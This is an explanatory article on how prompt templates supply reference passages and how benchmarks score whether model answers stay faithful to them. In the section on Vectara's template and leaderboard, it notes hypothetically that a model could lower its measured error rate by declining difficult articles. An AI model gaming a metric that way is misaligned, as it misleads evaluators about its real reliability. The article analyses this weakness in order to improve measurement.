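# Reference passages in prompt templates and the faithfulness of model answers

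## Reference passages in prompts and what it means to be faithful to them

A prompt template is a fixed text with slots that a program fills in for each request to a language model. The fixed part usually holds an instruction and some rules about the output, and the slots hold what changes, such as a customer's question. Often one slot holds a reference passage, such as a news article, a contract or a page of a manual, from which the model should draw its answer. An answer is faithful if the passage supports every claim in it. Models sometimes add claims that the passage does not contain or get wrong what it does contain. Researchers have spent years measuring how often this happens and looking for wordings and methods that reduce these errors.

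Templates with such a slot are common in ordinary software. In *From Prompts to Templates*, Mao, He and Chen (2025) collected 2,163 templates from open-source projects, including some by Uber and Microsoft, and classified their parts. About half (50.9%) had a slot for "knowledge input", meaning the main text the model works on. The share with a passage to answer from must be somewhat lower, since code snippets also count as knowledge input. Nearly half of the constraints in the templates were prohibitions, and some of these were against made-up content, with wording such as "don't try to make up an answer" and "don't give information outside the document".

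### How a passage gets into the prompt

Sometimes a person picks the passage, but in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system finds passages that match the question and inserts them into the prompt before the model answers. The practice grew out of two older research tasks, summarisation and reading comprehension. For reading comprehension, *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced over 50,000 questions that look answerable from a paragraph but are not, so a system had to detect when the paragraph had no answer as well as find answers. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) then showed that a general language model could answer questions about a document in its input without using the training examples for that task. The name RAG comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP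 Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), which describes connecting a Wikipedia search system to a text generator and training the two together.

Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words, and for each question the search system fetched the closest matches. The generator received the question joined to a chunk, and the system combined its predictions across the chunks. They called the generator's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, its "parametric memory". Memory here means whatever a model learned in training and can state without a passage. A model that answers with no passage in the prompt is answering closed-book. A model can still use its memory when the prompt includes a passage. On one set of questions, the system answered correctly in 11.8% of cases where none of the retrieved chunks contained the answer, though clues in the chunks may account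 for some of these.

Developers put reference passages in prompts mostly for practical reasons. A developer can replace a document far more easily than retrain a model, and a reader can inspect the document afterwards. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering*, a guide for developers, lists two common reasons for adding material to a prompt: to give the model data from outside its training, such as a firm's private files, and to restrict the answer to sources the developer has chosen. The guide also uses the term RAG loosely, for almost any way of adding relevant text to a prompt.

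Before the model processes the prompt, a program converts the instruction, passage and question into one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), in which the slots no longer exist. The model then continues that sequence. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation of a widely used software library, explains that chat systems work this way too. The developer's instructions and the user's messages look like separate items in the code, but the program joins them end to end, with special tokens to mark who is speaking.

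The passage therefore has no built-in authority. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, points out that a model has no inherent distinction between data and instructions, only a next token to predict. Nor does anything in the format make a model favor the passage over what it learned in training. If a model treats the passage as the source to follow, it does so because of its training and the wording of the prompt. Developers can make the passage's boundaries easier to find by adding tags, though these are just more text in the same sequence. OpenAI recommends tags that show where a supporting document begins and ends, and the sample templates in Anthropic's guide *Reduce hallucinations* wrap the document slot in such tags.

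### One template, line by line

Vectara, a company that sells tools for building RAG systems, runs a public leaderboard on which models summarise thousands of articles. A judge model, which scores whether a passage supports another model's answer, then checks each summary. The prompt template is a good example because it is the same for every model and only the article in the slot changes.

The opening line sets the task, a "concise and factual summary" of the passage. It uses "factual" loosely. Most researchers reserve the word for claims that are true of the world, whether or not the passage contains them, and the rest of the template requires something else.

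Under Rule 1, the model must summarise "using only the information in the given passage", must not infer, and must not use its "internal knowledge". The first and last requirements form a source-priority instruction, which settles whether the passage or the model's own knowledge takes priority when they disagree. The ban on inference is stricter than the usual definition of faithfulness. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, count paraphrases, and anything a reader can infer from the document, as supported. A model could therefore break Rule 1 by inferring something from the passage and still write a faithful summary.

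Rule 2 forbids any preamble or explanation, which suits automatic scoring because everything in the output should then be a claim about the article. Rule 3 caps the summary at 20 percent of the original's length. A short summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong, but it also leaves things out. Faithfulness does not measure omissions, so they require a second measure, coverage, which is the share of the passage's relevant facts that the answer reports. Rule 4, on keeping the passage's tone, affects meaning as well as style, since a summary that states a hedged claim flatly has changed the claim.

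The next instruction is to reply only "I am unable to summarize this text" if the text is missing, unreadable, irrelevant or insufficient. This reply is an abstention, a statement that the passage does not allow an answer. Because the wording is fixed, a simple program can recognise it. Vectara leaves abstentions out of the error rate, so a model could improve its score by declining the difficult articles. For this reason, Vectara separately reports how often each model answered.

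The last line is a slot, the word "passage" in braces, which the program replaces with the article. Nothing marks where the article ends. The template has no slot for a question because every request is for a summary. Templates for question answering need one. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests models with prompts that have separate parts for the instruction, the document and the user's request. One of those instructions reads "External sources and prior knowledge must not be used."

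Not every template is so strict. Mao and colleagues give an example that tells the model, when it does not know the answer, "you may make inferences, but make it clear in your answer". A reply could therefore break Vectara's rules and still be what that developer wanted.

### Faithful answers can be false

Since the passage is the only standard for faithfulness, a faithful answer repeats the passage's mistakes. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a collection of summaries with errors labelled by hand, gives the example of a passage that says "water has a smell". An answer that water is odorless would be true but unfaithful to that passage. To fill all four cells of a table of truth against faithfulness, suppose the passage also correctly says that water boils at 100 °C at sea level.

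| | True of the world | False of the world |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful to the passage** | Water boils at 100 °C at sea level. | Water has a smell. |
| **Unfaithful to the passage** | Water is odorless. | Water boils at 50 °C at sea level. |

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives an example closer to real use. A document gives a false location for the 2024 Summer Olympics, the user asks where they took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. This answer is wrong because the user asked what the document says, even though Paris is where the Games took place. A lawyer who asks what a contract says would have good reason to object to the same behaviour.

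### A refund policy

Suppose a shop's policy reads: "Customers may claim a full refund within 45 days of delivery. Items must be unused." Many other shops allow 30 days, so 30 probably appears far more often than 45 as a refund period in a model's training data. The shop's prompt template contains instructions to answer using only the policy, and to reply "The policy does not cover this" if the answer is not there.

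| Customer's question | Model's answer | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| How long do I have to claim a refund? | 45 days from delivery. | Faithful |
| How long do I have to claim a refund? | 30 days from delivery. | Contradiction: the policy rules it out |
| How long do I have to claim a refund? | 45 days from delivery, and the shop pays the return postage. | Unsupported claim: the policy has nothing on postage |
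| How soon will the money reach my account? | The policy does not cover this. | Abstention |

The deadline question involves a conflict, meaning that the passage and the model's memory give different answers. The policy is also a sufficient passage for that question, meaning that it has enough information for a definite, plausible answer, so an abstention would be a failure. The policy is insufficient for the bank transfer question, so the abstention is right. An abstention doesn't have to use the template's exact words. The scoring model in *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test built on unanswerable questions, is instructed to also count replies that express high uncertainty or point out a problem with the question, but not direct answers without enough of a caveat.

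The answer "45 days from delivery" is faithful but incomplete, because it omits the condition that the item must be unused. "Your parcel came on 1 March, so you have until 15 April" is not stated in the policy, but it follows from the policy and the customer's delivery date, so it is faithful under the usual definition (though it would break Vectara's ban on inference). If the shop moved to 60 days last week and nobody updated the file, "45 days" is still a faithful answer, but it gives the customer the wrong deadline because the file is out of date.

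### True additions, and which source wins

Researchers disagree about whether a true addition is an error. Maynez and colleagues discuss an article about the London mayoral race that never mentions the year. A model's summary added "2016", and so did a journalist's. They argue that such additions are acceptable when they are correct and improve the summary, as background knowledge does in a good sports report. In their own data, however, over 90% of the additions from outside the article were wrong. The systems they tested are now very old, so this figure should not be applied to current models. Readers still cannot tell a correct addition from a wrong one by looking at the passage. For example, the line about return postage may well be true, but they cannot confirm it from the shop's policy.

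The usual vocabulary makes the disagreement harder to follow. "Hallucination" can mean a false claim or an unfaithful one, and studies define "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucinations differently. For Maynez and colleagues, "2016" is extrinsic because it comes from outside the document. Bao and colleagues use "extrinsic" only for additions that are also not factual, and would call this one "benign". Bang and colleagues use "extrinsic" for text that is inconsistent with the model's training data, and "intrinsic" for content the input does not support. "Contradiction" and "unsupported claim" are plainer, and they distinguish two faults that a shop might want to treat very differently.

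Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, try to unify the definitions by asking test designers to state their assumptions. They split an output into separate claims and label each one true, false or unknown. The labels depend on a reference world (what counts as true), on which part of that world is relevant to the request, and on a "conflict policy" that determines which source takes precedence when sources disagree. An output contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false. In one example, a news article reports that a company had revenue of $2.1 billion and missed analysts' expectations. A summary gives the correct revenue but says the company beat expectations. With the article as the only authority, that claim is false, so the summary contains a hallucination.

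Under this definition, a claim that the source neither supports nor rules out can receive the third value, unknown, which doesn't count as a hallucination. The postage line would then pass if the policy is the entire reference world, whereas Jacovi and colleagues mark down a response for even one informative claim that the prompt doesn't support. The stricter rule seems better for a shop that has to honour what its assistant promises.

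The conflict policy is the more useful part of the proposal because a developer can write it into a template. Liu and colleagues imagine a passage in which Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, a model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. This reply counts as a contradiction if the passage takes priority over real-world facts, and as a correct answer otherwise. The refund template gives the passage priority by instructing the model to use only the refund policy. Without such an instruction, two careful graders could reasonably mark the same reply differently.

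## How faithfulness is measured and how current models score

People can score an answer's faithfulness by reading it against the passage, but that is slow and expensive, so most published scores come from a judge model. The usual procedure is to split the answer into claims, test each claim against the passage, and combine the verdicts into a score.

### From claims to a score

Take the answer "45 days from delivery, and the shop pays the return postage", from the refund example. It contains two claims, one about the deadline and one about postage. A judge model compares each claim with the policy and labels it. Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, used the labels "supported", "contradicted" and "unverifiable" (the same as unsupported). Here the deadline is supported and the postage is unverifiable. The simplest way to combine the labels is to calculate the supported share,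 which researchers call precision:

precision = supported claims ÷ all claims in the answer

This answer's precision is 1/2, but the figure depends on how finely the judge splits the text into claims. If the judge treats "45 days" and "from delivery" as separate claims, the same answer scores 2/3. Precision scores are therefore comparable only when the same program did the splitting.

Precision also gives every claim the same weight. Santillana tested models on questions about Formula 1 race strategy, with timing data as the passage. In one case, GPT-5.4-mini explained how a driver tried to use the timing of a pit stop to get ahead of a rival. The data supported six of its eight claims, including the laps on which both drivers stopped, so its precision was 75%. But the model also wrote that the attempt had failed, when the data showed that it had worked, and the outcome is probably what a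 reader most wanted to know.

A stricter method passes an answer only if the passage supports every claim in it. The pit-stop explanation then scores zero, the same as an answer that is wrong throughout. Pass-or-fail scoring also puts long answers at a disadvantage. If a model gets 2% of its claims wrong, independently of each other, an answer with n claims has a 0.98ⁿ chance of passing, which is 90% for five claims, 82% for ten and 67% for twenty. Both leaderboards described below score whole answers, so an error rate of 10% means that the judge found a fault in one answer out of ten. The share of wrong claims could be much lower.

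Splitting an answer into claims doesn't always make the judge more accurate. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compares checking claims one at a time with checking whole summaries, using four sets of summaries that people had already labelled. It reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unfaithful summaries a judge catches and the share of faithful ones it passes, so guessing gets 50%. On the hardest set, the open version of Vectara's detector scored 66.7% with separate claims and 52.6% with whole summaries. (The set's creators had used this detector to pick difficult articles, which may have lowered the second figure.) GPT-4o, a much larger general model, did better with whole summaries, averaging up to 77.4% across the four sets against 73.0% with separate claims, though the prompts differed too. A claim cut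 out of its sentence may lose context that a large model could have used. Developers may still prefer to check claims separately because this shows them which sentence to fix.

Neither method shows where a claim came from, since a model can state from memory something that the passage also contains.

### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara replaced the articles behind its leaderboard in late 2025 because the best models' scores had bunched together at the top. The old set had 1,000 articles, with a median length of about 217 words according to Tamber and colleagues. The new set, which Vectara keeps private, has over 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, in ten fields, including law, medicine and sport. About half are straightforward, such as a first-person news article about panic attacks, and the rest are more like the reference manual for an electronic device, full of register names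 and pin numbers.

Each model summarises every article using the template from the previous section. Vectara's detector, HHEM (Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model), then gives each summary a score between 0 and 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The published rate is the percentage of summaries that score below 0.5. A summary with one doubtful detail that scores 0.49 therefore counts the same as a mostly invented one that scores 0.02.

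Refusals don't count in the rate, so Vectara's launch ranking of the top 25 included only models that answered at least 95% of the time. Refusing can still improve a model's score. If a model would get 100 out of 1,000 summaries wrong but declines 50 of those 100, it still answers 95% of the time, and its rate falls from 10% to 5.3%. No model is likely to refuse that selectively, but refusals alone could account for a small difference between two models.

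At launch, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%, and models from Mistral, DeepSeek and IBM had slightly higher rates. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released as its most capable model, had a rate of 13.6% and ranked outside the top 25. Rates were generally higher than on the old articles, and they rose with an article's length and complexity. A model's rates from before and after the change therefore can't be compared directly.

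Vectara sells both the detector that does the scoring and a tool that corrects hallucinations, and it offers them to readers at the end of its launch article. A leaderboard that shows leading models making frequent errors is good advertising for these products. The figures may still be accurate, but outsiders cannot rerun the test because the test articles are private.

### FACTS Grounding

FACTS Grounding, from Google, tests longer and more varied answers. The original 2024 release had 1,719 examples, according to Google DeepMind (2024). The documents are up to 32,000 tokens long, and each request calls for a long answer, such as a summary of a medical study's findings. The people who wrote the requests avoided ones that needed expert knowledge or mathematical reasoning, so failures should mostly come from not sticking to the document. Kaggle, Google's data science platform, keeps the private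 examples, tests the models and publishes the results, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

The second version, described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), uses the same examples with new judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 each decide whether the document or the request supports every claim that needs support. They then check whether the answer serves the request, because a vague answer could otherwise pass easily. For example, if a user asks for the main reasons that revenue fell in the third quarter, a model might reply, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The document supports this answer, but it fails because it gives no specific reasons. The final score is the average of the two judges' pass rates.

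Cheng and colleagues published the scores below in December 2025, along with scores on closed-book questions about facts found in Wikipedia. The margins of error for the first column are about two percentage points, or three for Claude Opus 4.5.

| Model | Grounding (%) | Closed-book questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 30.7 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 |
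| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 30.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 | 43.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 | 51.5 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 |

Greater factual knowledge did not make these models more faithful. Gemini 3 Pro scored much higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the closed-book questions but lower on grounding. GPT-5.1, though newer, also scored well below GPT-5 on grounding.

The two judge models rank second and third in the grounding column. Models tend to rate their own output more highly, so Cheng and colleagues used judges from two different developers to reduce this bias. Averaging the two judges' scores halves the effect of one judge's bias, but Claude and Grok models have no judge from their own family that might raise their scores.

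By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led the grounding table with 76.17%, according to The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter that follows AI benchmarks. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all released stronger models since then, so these scores show how models did in late 2025 and early 2026.

### How judge errors distort the scores

Judge models miss some bad summaries and wrongly flag some good ones, and these mistakes do not cancel out. If 50 out of 1,000 summaries contain an error, the true rate is 5%. A judge that catches 80% of the bad summaries flags 40 of them. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 950 good summaries, that adds 47.5 flags on average. The measured error rate is then 8.75%, and 54% of the flags are false because there are far more good summaries than bad ones.

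In general:

reported rate = (share of bad answers caught × true rate) + (share of good answers wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

Under the same judge, a model that never makes an error would still have a reported rate of 5%, and a model with a true rate of 10% would have a reported rate of 12.5%. The second model makes twice as many errors as the one reported at 8.75%, but its reported rate is only about 1.4 times as high. The models are still ranked correctly as long as the judge makes mistakes at the same rates for all of them. If it wrongly flags 3% of one model's good summaries and 10% of another's, two models with the same true rate of 5% would have reported rates of 6.9% and 13.5%.

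The FACTS judges have this problem too. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human ratings of 320 answers. The counts here are calculated from their published percentages. People passed 252 answers and failed 68. GPT-5 flagged 46 of the 68 bad answers, but also 69 good ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 33 bad answers and 42 good ones. More than half of each judge's flags were false. A judge that passed everything would have agreed with people 79% of the time, compared with 72% for GPT-5 and 76% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it would have found no errors. Instead of using overall agreement, Cheng and colleagues chose judges by a measure that gives equal weight to how well they identify good and bad answers.

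On average, the two judges passed about 70% of these 320 answers, while people passed 79%. If the judges wrongly failed good answers at the same rate everywhere, a perfectly faithful model would score only about 78%. The leading models already score close to that. The judges may well make this error less often with newer models that give clearer answers, so 78% is not a firm ceiling. But a score of 74% does not mean that a quarter of the model's answers contain something unsupported.

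Bao and colleagues built FaithBench to test judges on difficult cases. It has 75 articles from Vectara's older leaderboard, each with summaries by ten models. The researchers picked articles whose summaries existing detectors had disagreed about. Most detectors had an accuracy near 50% against the human labels, about what guessing would achieve. This is partly due to the selection, because when two detectors disagree about a summary, exactly one is right, so their average accuracy on such summaries is 50%. On an easier set of summaries, GPT-4o reached a balanced accuracy of 85.1% in tests by Tamber and colleagues.

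Tamber and colleagues then tried to build a better judge, FaithJudge. Before it scores a summary, the judge model receives other models' summaries of the same article, with the errors people marked in them. Since different models often make similar mistakes with an article, these examples show the judge what to look for. To test it, they gave the judge nine of the ten labelled summaries of each FaithBench article and asked it to score the tenth. The best version, with OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, flagged 322 of 396 summaries with an unwanted error (81%) and passed 176 of 203 clean ones (87%). Its balanced accuracy was therefore 84%, compared with 68.8% for the best result without the examples.

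This is a large improvement, but it would not be enough to measure a low error rate. If the judge made mistakes this often on a set of summaries with a true error rate of 5%, it would report about 17%, and three quarters of its flags would be false. The judge should do better on ordinary articles than on FaithBench, where the cases are hard by design. FaithJudge also requires people to label several summaries of an article first, so a company cannot use it immediately on a new document.

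Some of the disagreement between judges and people is over whether a summary may add true information that isn't in the source. Of the 84 FaithBench summaries labeled "benign" for such additions, FaithJudge flagged 34 and passed 50. Tamber and colleagues left them out of the accuracy figures because their status is ambiguous. An organization that bans all outside information would want all 84 flagged, and the result suggests that it would have to give the judge that rule explicitly.

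### Do reasoning models make more errors?

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, can still stray from an article. At the launch of Vectara's new leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 3 Pro all had error rates above 10%.

The launch article doesn't explain the gap. These models may draw more conclusions of their own from the article they summarize, and the detector may wrongly flag even those that follow from the text. They may also fit more claims into each summary, which lowers the pass rate even if each claim is just as reliable. Or they may make more mistakes. False flags could explain the gap only if they were much more common for some models than others, since the detector flagged just 3.3% of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's summaries, rightly or wrongly. Checking a sample of flagged summaries from each model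 could settle much of this.

Other leaderboards do not show the same pattern. Tamber and colleagues also run one that uses FaithJudge, and the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives results for twelve of its models. Two reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro (6.65%) and a newer version of DeepSeek-R1 (9.78%), had lower error rates than GPT-4o (15.85%) and Llama 3.3 70B (16.44%), which are not reasoning models. The results on FACTS Grounding are mixed. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored below GPT-4.1, which does not reason before answering, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored far above it. GPT-5.2, which was in first place in March 2026, is also a reasoning model.

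There is little evidence that reasoning generally makes models less faithful. Vectara tested particular models from 2025 with one detector and one template, and scores can shift when the template changes. The models differed in size and training as well as in whether they reasoned. A better test would run the same model on the same articles with and without reasoning, then have people check the summaries.

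### What a short answer leaves out

Even with a perfect judge, a model could raise its precision by saying less. Suppose ten facts in a passage matter to a question, and an answer states four of them correctly and nothing else. Its precision is 4/4, or 100%, but its coverage is 4/10, or 40%. Another answer correctly states nine of the facts and adds one unsupported claim, so its precision and coverage are both 90%. The shorter answer scores higher on precision and under pass-or-fail scoring, though many readers would learn more from the longer one.

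One way to reward both qualities is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and coverage (the name has nothing to do with motor racing):

F1 = 2 × precision × coverage ÷ (precision + coverage)

The short answer scores 57% and the longer one scores 90%. The harmonic mean of precision and coverage stays close to the lower of the two, so perfect precision cannot make up for poor coverage. A shop might still prefer the short answer if a single invented promise would harm it more than several omissions.

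Coverage is harder to measure than precision because someone has to decide which facts matter. Santillana therefore chose Formula 1, where public timing data contains a complete set of checkable facts about each decision, such as the laps on which drivers stopped, the tyres they changed to and the time they gained. A program can list these facts and count how many an explanation reports. Santillana tested six leading models in English, Spanish and Portuguese.

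| Model and language | Precision (%) | Coverage (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, English | 89.7 | 73.0 | 80.5 |
| Grok 4.3, English | 87.8 | 83.8 | 85.8 |
| GPT-5.5, English | 86.1 | 52.8 | 65.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Portuguese | 81.5 | 84.4 | 82.9 |
| Grok 4.3, Portuguese | 88.7 | 46.2 | 60.8 |
| GPT-5.5, Portuguese | 88.6 | 51.1 | 64.8 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 illustrates the difference between precision and F1 better than Santillana's main example, Grok 4.3 in Portuguese. Sonnet had the lowest precision of the six models in both Spanish and Portuguese but the highest F1 in both. In Portuguese it made almost 12 claims per answer, compared with about four for Grok. Grok had the highest precision in Portuguese and the lowest F1 because it left out more than half of the relevant facts. However, its lead in precision over GPT-5.5 was only 0.1 points, and in English it had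 the highest F1. Part of the gap between Grok's English and Portuguese results may also come from a safety filter on the hosting platform, which blocked 71 of its English prompts and only three of its Portuguese ones.

The scores depend on a model that extracts the claims. Santillana's scores agreed only moderately with those of an independent judge model (a correlation of 0.55 across 120 explanations), and no people checked them. But the models ranked in the same order when a model from a different developer extracted the claims, which makes the rankings more believable than the exact percentages. Santillana repeated the test with weather forecasts, where each record lists the temperature, wind, chance of rain and sky conditions, and again the most precise model was not the most complete.

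To raise coverage, Santillana tried a prompt that told five of the models to state every fact the data supported and named the types of fact to include. Average coverage fell from 60% to 47%, and only two of the five models improved. Santillana concludes that the original prompt was not to blame for low coverage. One alternative wording is weak evidence for that, especially as the drop is hard to explain, but it does show that a developer should measure coverage after adding an instruction to be complete.

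The leaderboards only partly deal with omissions. Vectara reports the average length of each model's summaries, which gives a rough idea of how much they contain. The FACTS check on whether an answer serves the request removes empty replies, but an answer with four of the ten relevant facts could well pass it. In a related test by Cheng and colleagues, which uses questions about images, people wrote a list of essential facts for each question, and an answer had to cover those facts as well as avoid contradictions. GPT-5 was better than Gemini 2.5 Pro at avoiding contradictions (64.7% of answers had none, against 58.8%), while Gemini was better at covering the essential facts (67.7% against 59.9%). The same approach would work for written passages, but people would have to read every document and decide what a good answer must include.

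## What changes when a passage is added to the prompt

A passage that contains the answer usually removes most of a model's factual errors. If the model has to search for its own sources, the improvement is smaller, and in some subjects there is none. The best evidence comes from studies that ask the same model the same questions with and without a source.

### How often models guess without a passage

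Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a closed-book test from a company that compares models independently. It has factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should have admitted that it did not know:

guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + abstentions)

The formula omits correct answers, so a lucky guess does not raise the rate. GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol had 55%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Some other leading models guess far less. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives rates of 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, compared with 50% for Claude Opus 5.5.

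How many wrong answers a user sees also depends on how much the model knows. The table below gives rounded percentages of all questions, most of them calculated using the company's published net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

| Model, closed-book | Correct | Wrong | Partly right or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 |
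| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 |

Fable 5.2 guesses on more than half of the questions it cannot answer correctly, but it answers so many questions correctly that it still gives fewer wrong answers than Opus 5.5. The table also suggests that a passage would help these models in different ways. Gemini 4 Argon makes few errors that a passage could remove, so a passage would mostly help it answer questions it now declines. Opus 5.5 could both answer more questions and make fewer errors.

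Guessing rates can change quickly from one model to the next. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported rates of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra on an earlier version of the test.

The kind of question matters too. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, asked models 350 short questions, some about invented artworks and research papers and others about real but obscure ones. The models were more likely to abstain on the invented items and to guess on the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that the obscure items left some traces in training, enough to make a guess worthwhile. If so, a passage should be most useful for facts that a model has half learned, because it is likely to get those wrong without warning.

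### When the right document is supplied

In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) asked five models 50 questions about mouth cancer, with and without passages from the German clinical guideline. A program cut the 156-page guideline into chunks of about 400 tokens, ranked them against each question and put the best five into the prompt. This search was easy because the collection held only the right document. The instructions were the same in both conditions and did not require the models to answer only from the passages.

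A judge model, Claude Sonnet 5, compared each answer with a reference answer taken from the guideline. It flagged answers that contradicted the reference or established medical knowledge, or that made up details. The flags therefore measure factual errors, not faithfulness to the five passages. The judge also rated each answer's accuracy from 1 to 5.

| Model | Flagged without passages (%) | Flagged with passages (%) | Gain in accuracy rating |
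|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 64 | 4 | +0.86 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58 | 6 | +0.72 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 36 | 4 | +0.94 |
| GPT-5 | 28 | 4 | +0.30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26 | 2 | +0.36 |

Each condition had 50 answers, so 2% is one answer. Across the five models, the number of flagged answers fell from 106 to 10 out of 250. Vollmer and colleagues repeated the comparison with 25 new questions, and the flagged share fell from 32% to 1%.

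The accuracy gains for GPT-5 and DeepSeek were too small to rule out chance. Both models already had high ratings, so the scale left them little room to improve. But their flagged answers fell about as steeply as the other models' did. Without the guideline, a strong model probably recalls the main recommendation correctly but adds a wrong detail that the guideline would have corrected, such as the grade of evidence.

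The passages also made answers shorter, from an average of 484 words to 264. This could explain some of the improvement, but flagged answers fell by about as much after Vollmer and colleagues adjusted for length. Accuracy ratings also rose, so the shorter answers do not seem to have lost the main points.

In another condition, the researchers skipped the search and gave DeepSeek the correct section of the guideline for each question. None of its 50 answers was flagged, compared with one when the program searched and 13 closed-book. Its average accuracy was 4.96 out of 5. This is about the closest the study comes to testing the effect of a good passage alone, though it covers only one model.

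The direction of these results is more certain than their size. In an earlier round, three specialists found errors in 7.3% of answers from a GPT-5 assistant with the guideline, and in 1.3% to 10% of answers from four models without it. That round compared different models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the guideline. The specialists found errors in only 1.3% of Mistral's closed-book answers in that round, whereas the judge later flagged 36%. When the same specialists rated the answers in the second round, they flagged 16.5% overall, close to the judge's 18.2%, so they seem to have applied a much stricter standard the second time.

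The specialists were also not supposed to know which answers had used the guideline. A program removed the citations, but the specialists still guessed correctly 98.5% of the time. Vollmer and colleagues therefore relied more on the judge model, which wasn't told which answers had used the guideline either. But it may have picked up the same clues and favored answers that sounded like a guideline.

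Other clinical studies mostly report similar results. *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting* cites large medical benchmarks in which retrieval raised small models to the level of larger ones, consistent with the bigger accuracy gains for the weaker models above. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI*, a paper on interpreting epileptic seizures, summarises three direct comparisons. Retrieval eliminated hallucinated answers to questions about contrast agents for medical scans and cut hallucinations by more than 40% in public-health questions. But on questions about antibiotics to prevent a heart infection, retrieval left one model's accuracy about the same and lowered that of two others, possibly because the models could already give the standard advice without it, in which case a passage would add little and could still cause errors.

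### When the model has to search

Web search can bring a model close to a perfect score on simple questions. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 with web search correctly answered 95.1% of the questions on SimpleQA, a test where each question has one short answer. About 3% of the test's items are faulty, so there is little left to improve.

HalluHard is meant to be more difficult. It has 950 opening questions about law, academic research, medical guidelines and programming, and another model asks two follow-up questions in each conversation. The prompt includes an instruction to cite a source for factual claims. For law, research and medical questions, a judge model takes five claims from each answer and reads the cited sources, including PDFs. A claim fails if the reference is wrong or the source does not support the claim. For programming questions, the whole answer fails if its code installs,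 imports or calls something that does not exist.

The table shows failure rates in percent for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without web search.

| Subject | GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
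| Programming | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

In the closed-book test, Opus 4.5 had to produce each citation from memory, and a true claim with the wrong citation counted as a failure. Its 84% failure rate on claims about research therefore does not mean that 84% of those claims were false. The judge also makes mistakes. In a check of just over 120 claims about research, it agreed with two human readers on 87.9% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim.

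Search halved the average failure rate for Opus 4.5 and cut it by 29% for GPT-5.2. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, which may do better. Search did not help GPT-5.2 on law or Opus 4.5 on programming. In both cases the failure rate rose by two or three points, which could easily be chance with at most 1,500 claims or 600 programs. On law, reasoning effort affected GPT-5.2's failure rate more than search did. Without search, the rate was 33.5% at medium effort and 25.7% at high effort.

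About 200 of HalluHard's 250 legal questions come from *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh and colleagues' Stanford study of commercial research tools for lawyers. HalluHard tests general models on these questions, so its results do not show how well the commercial tools work now.

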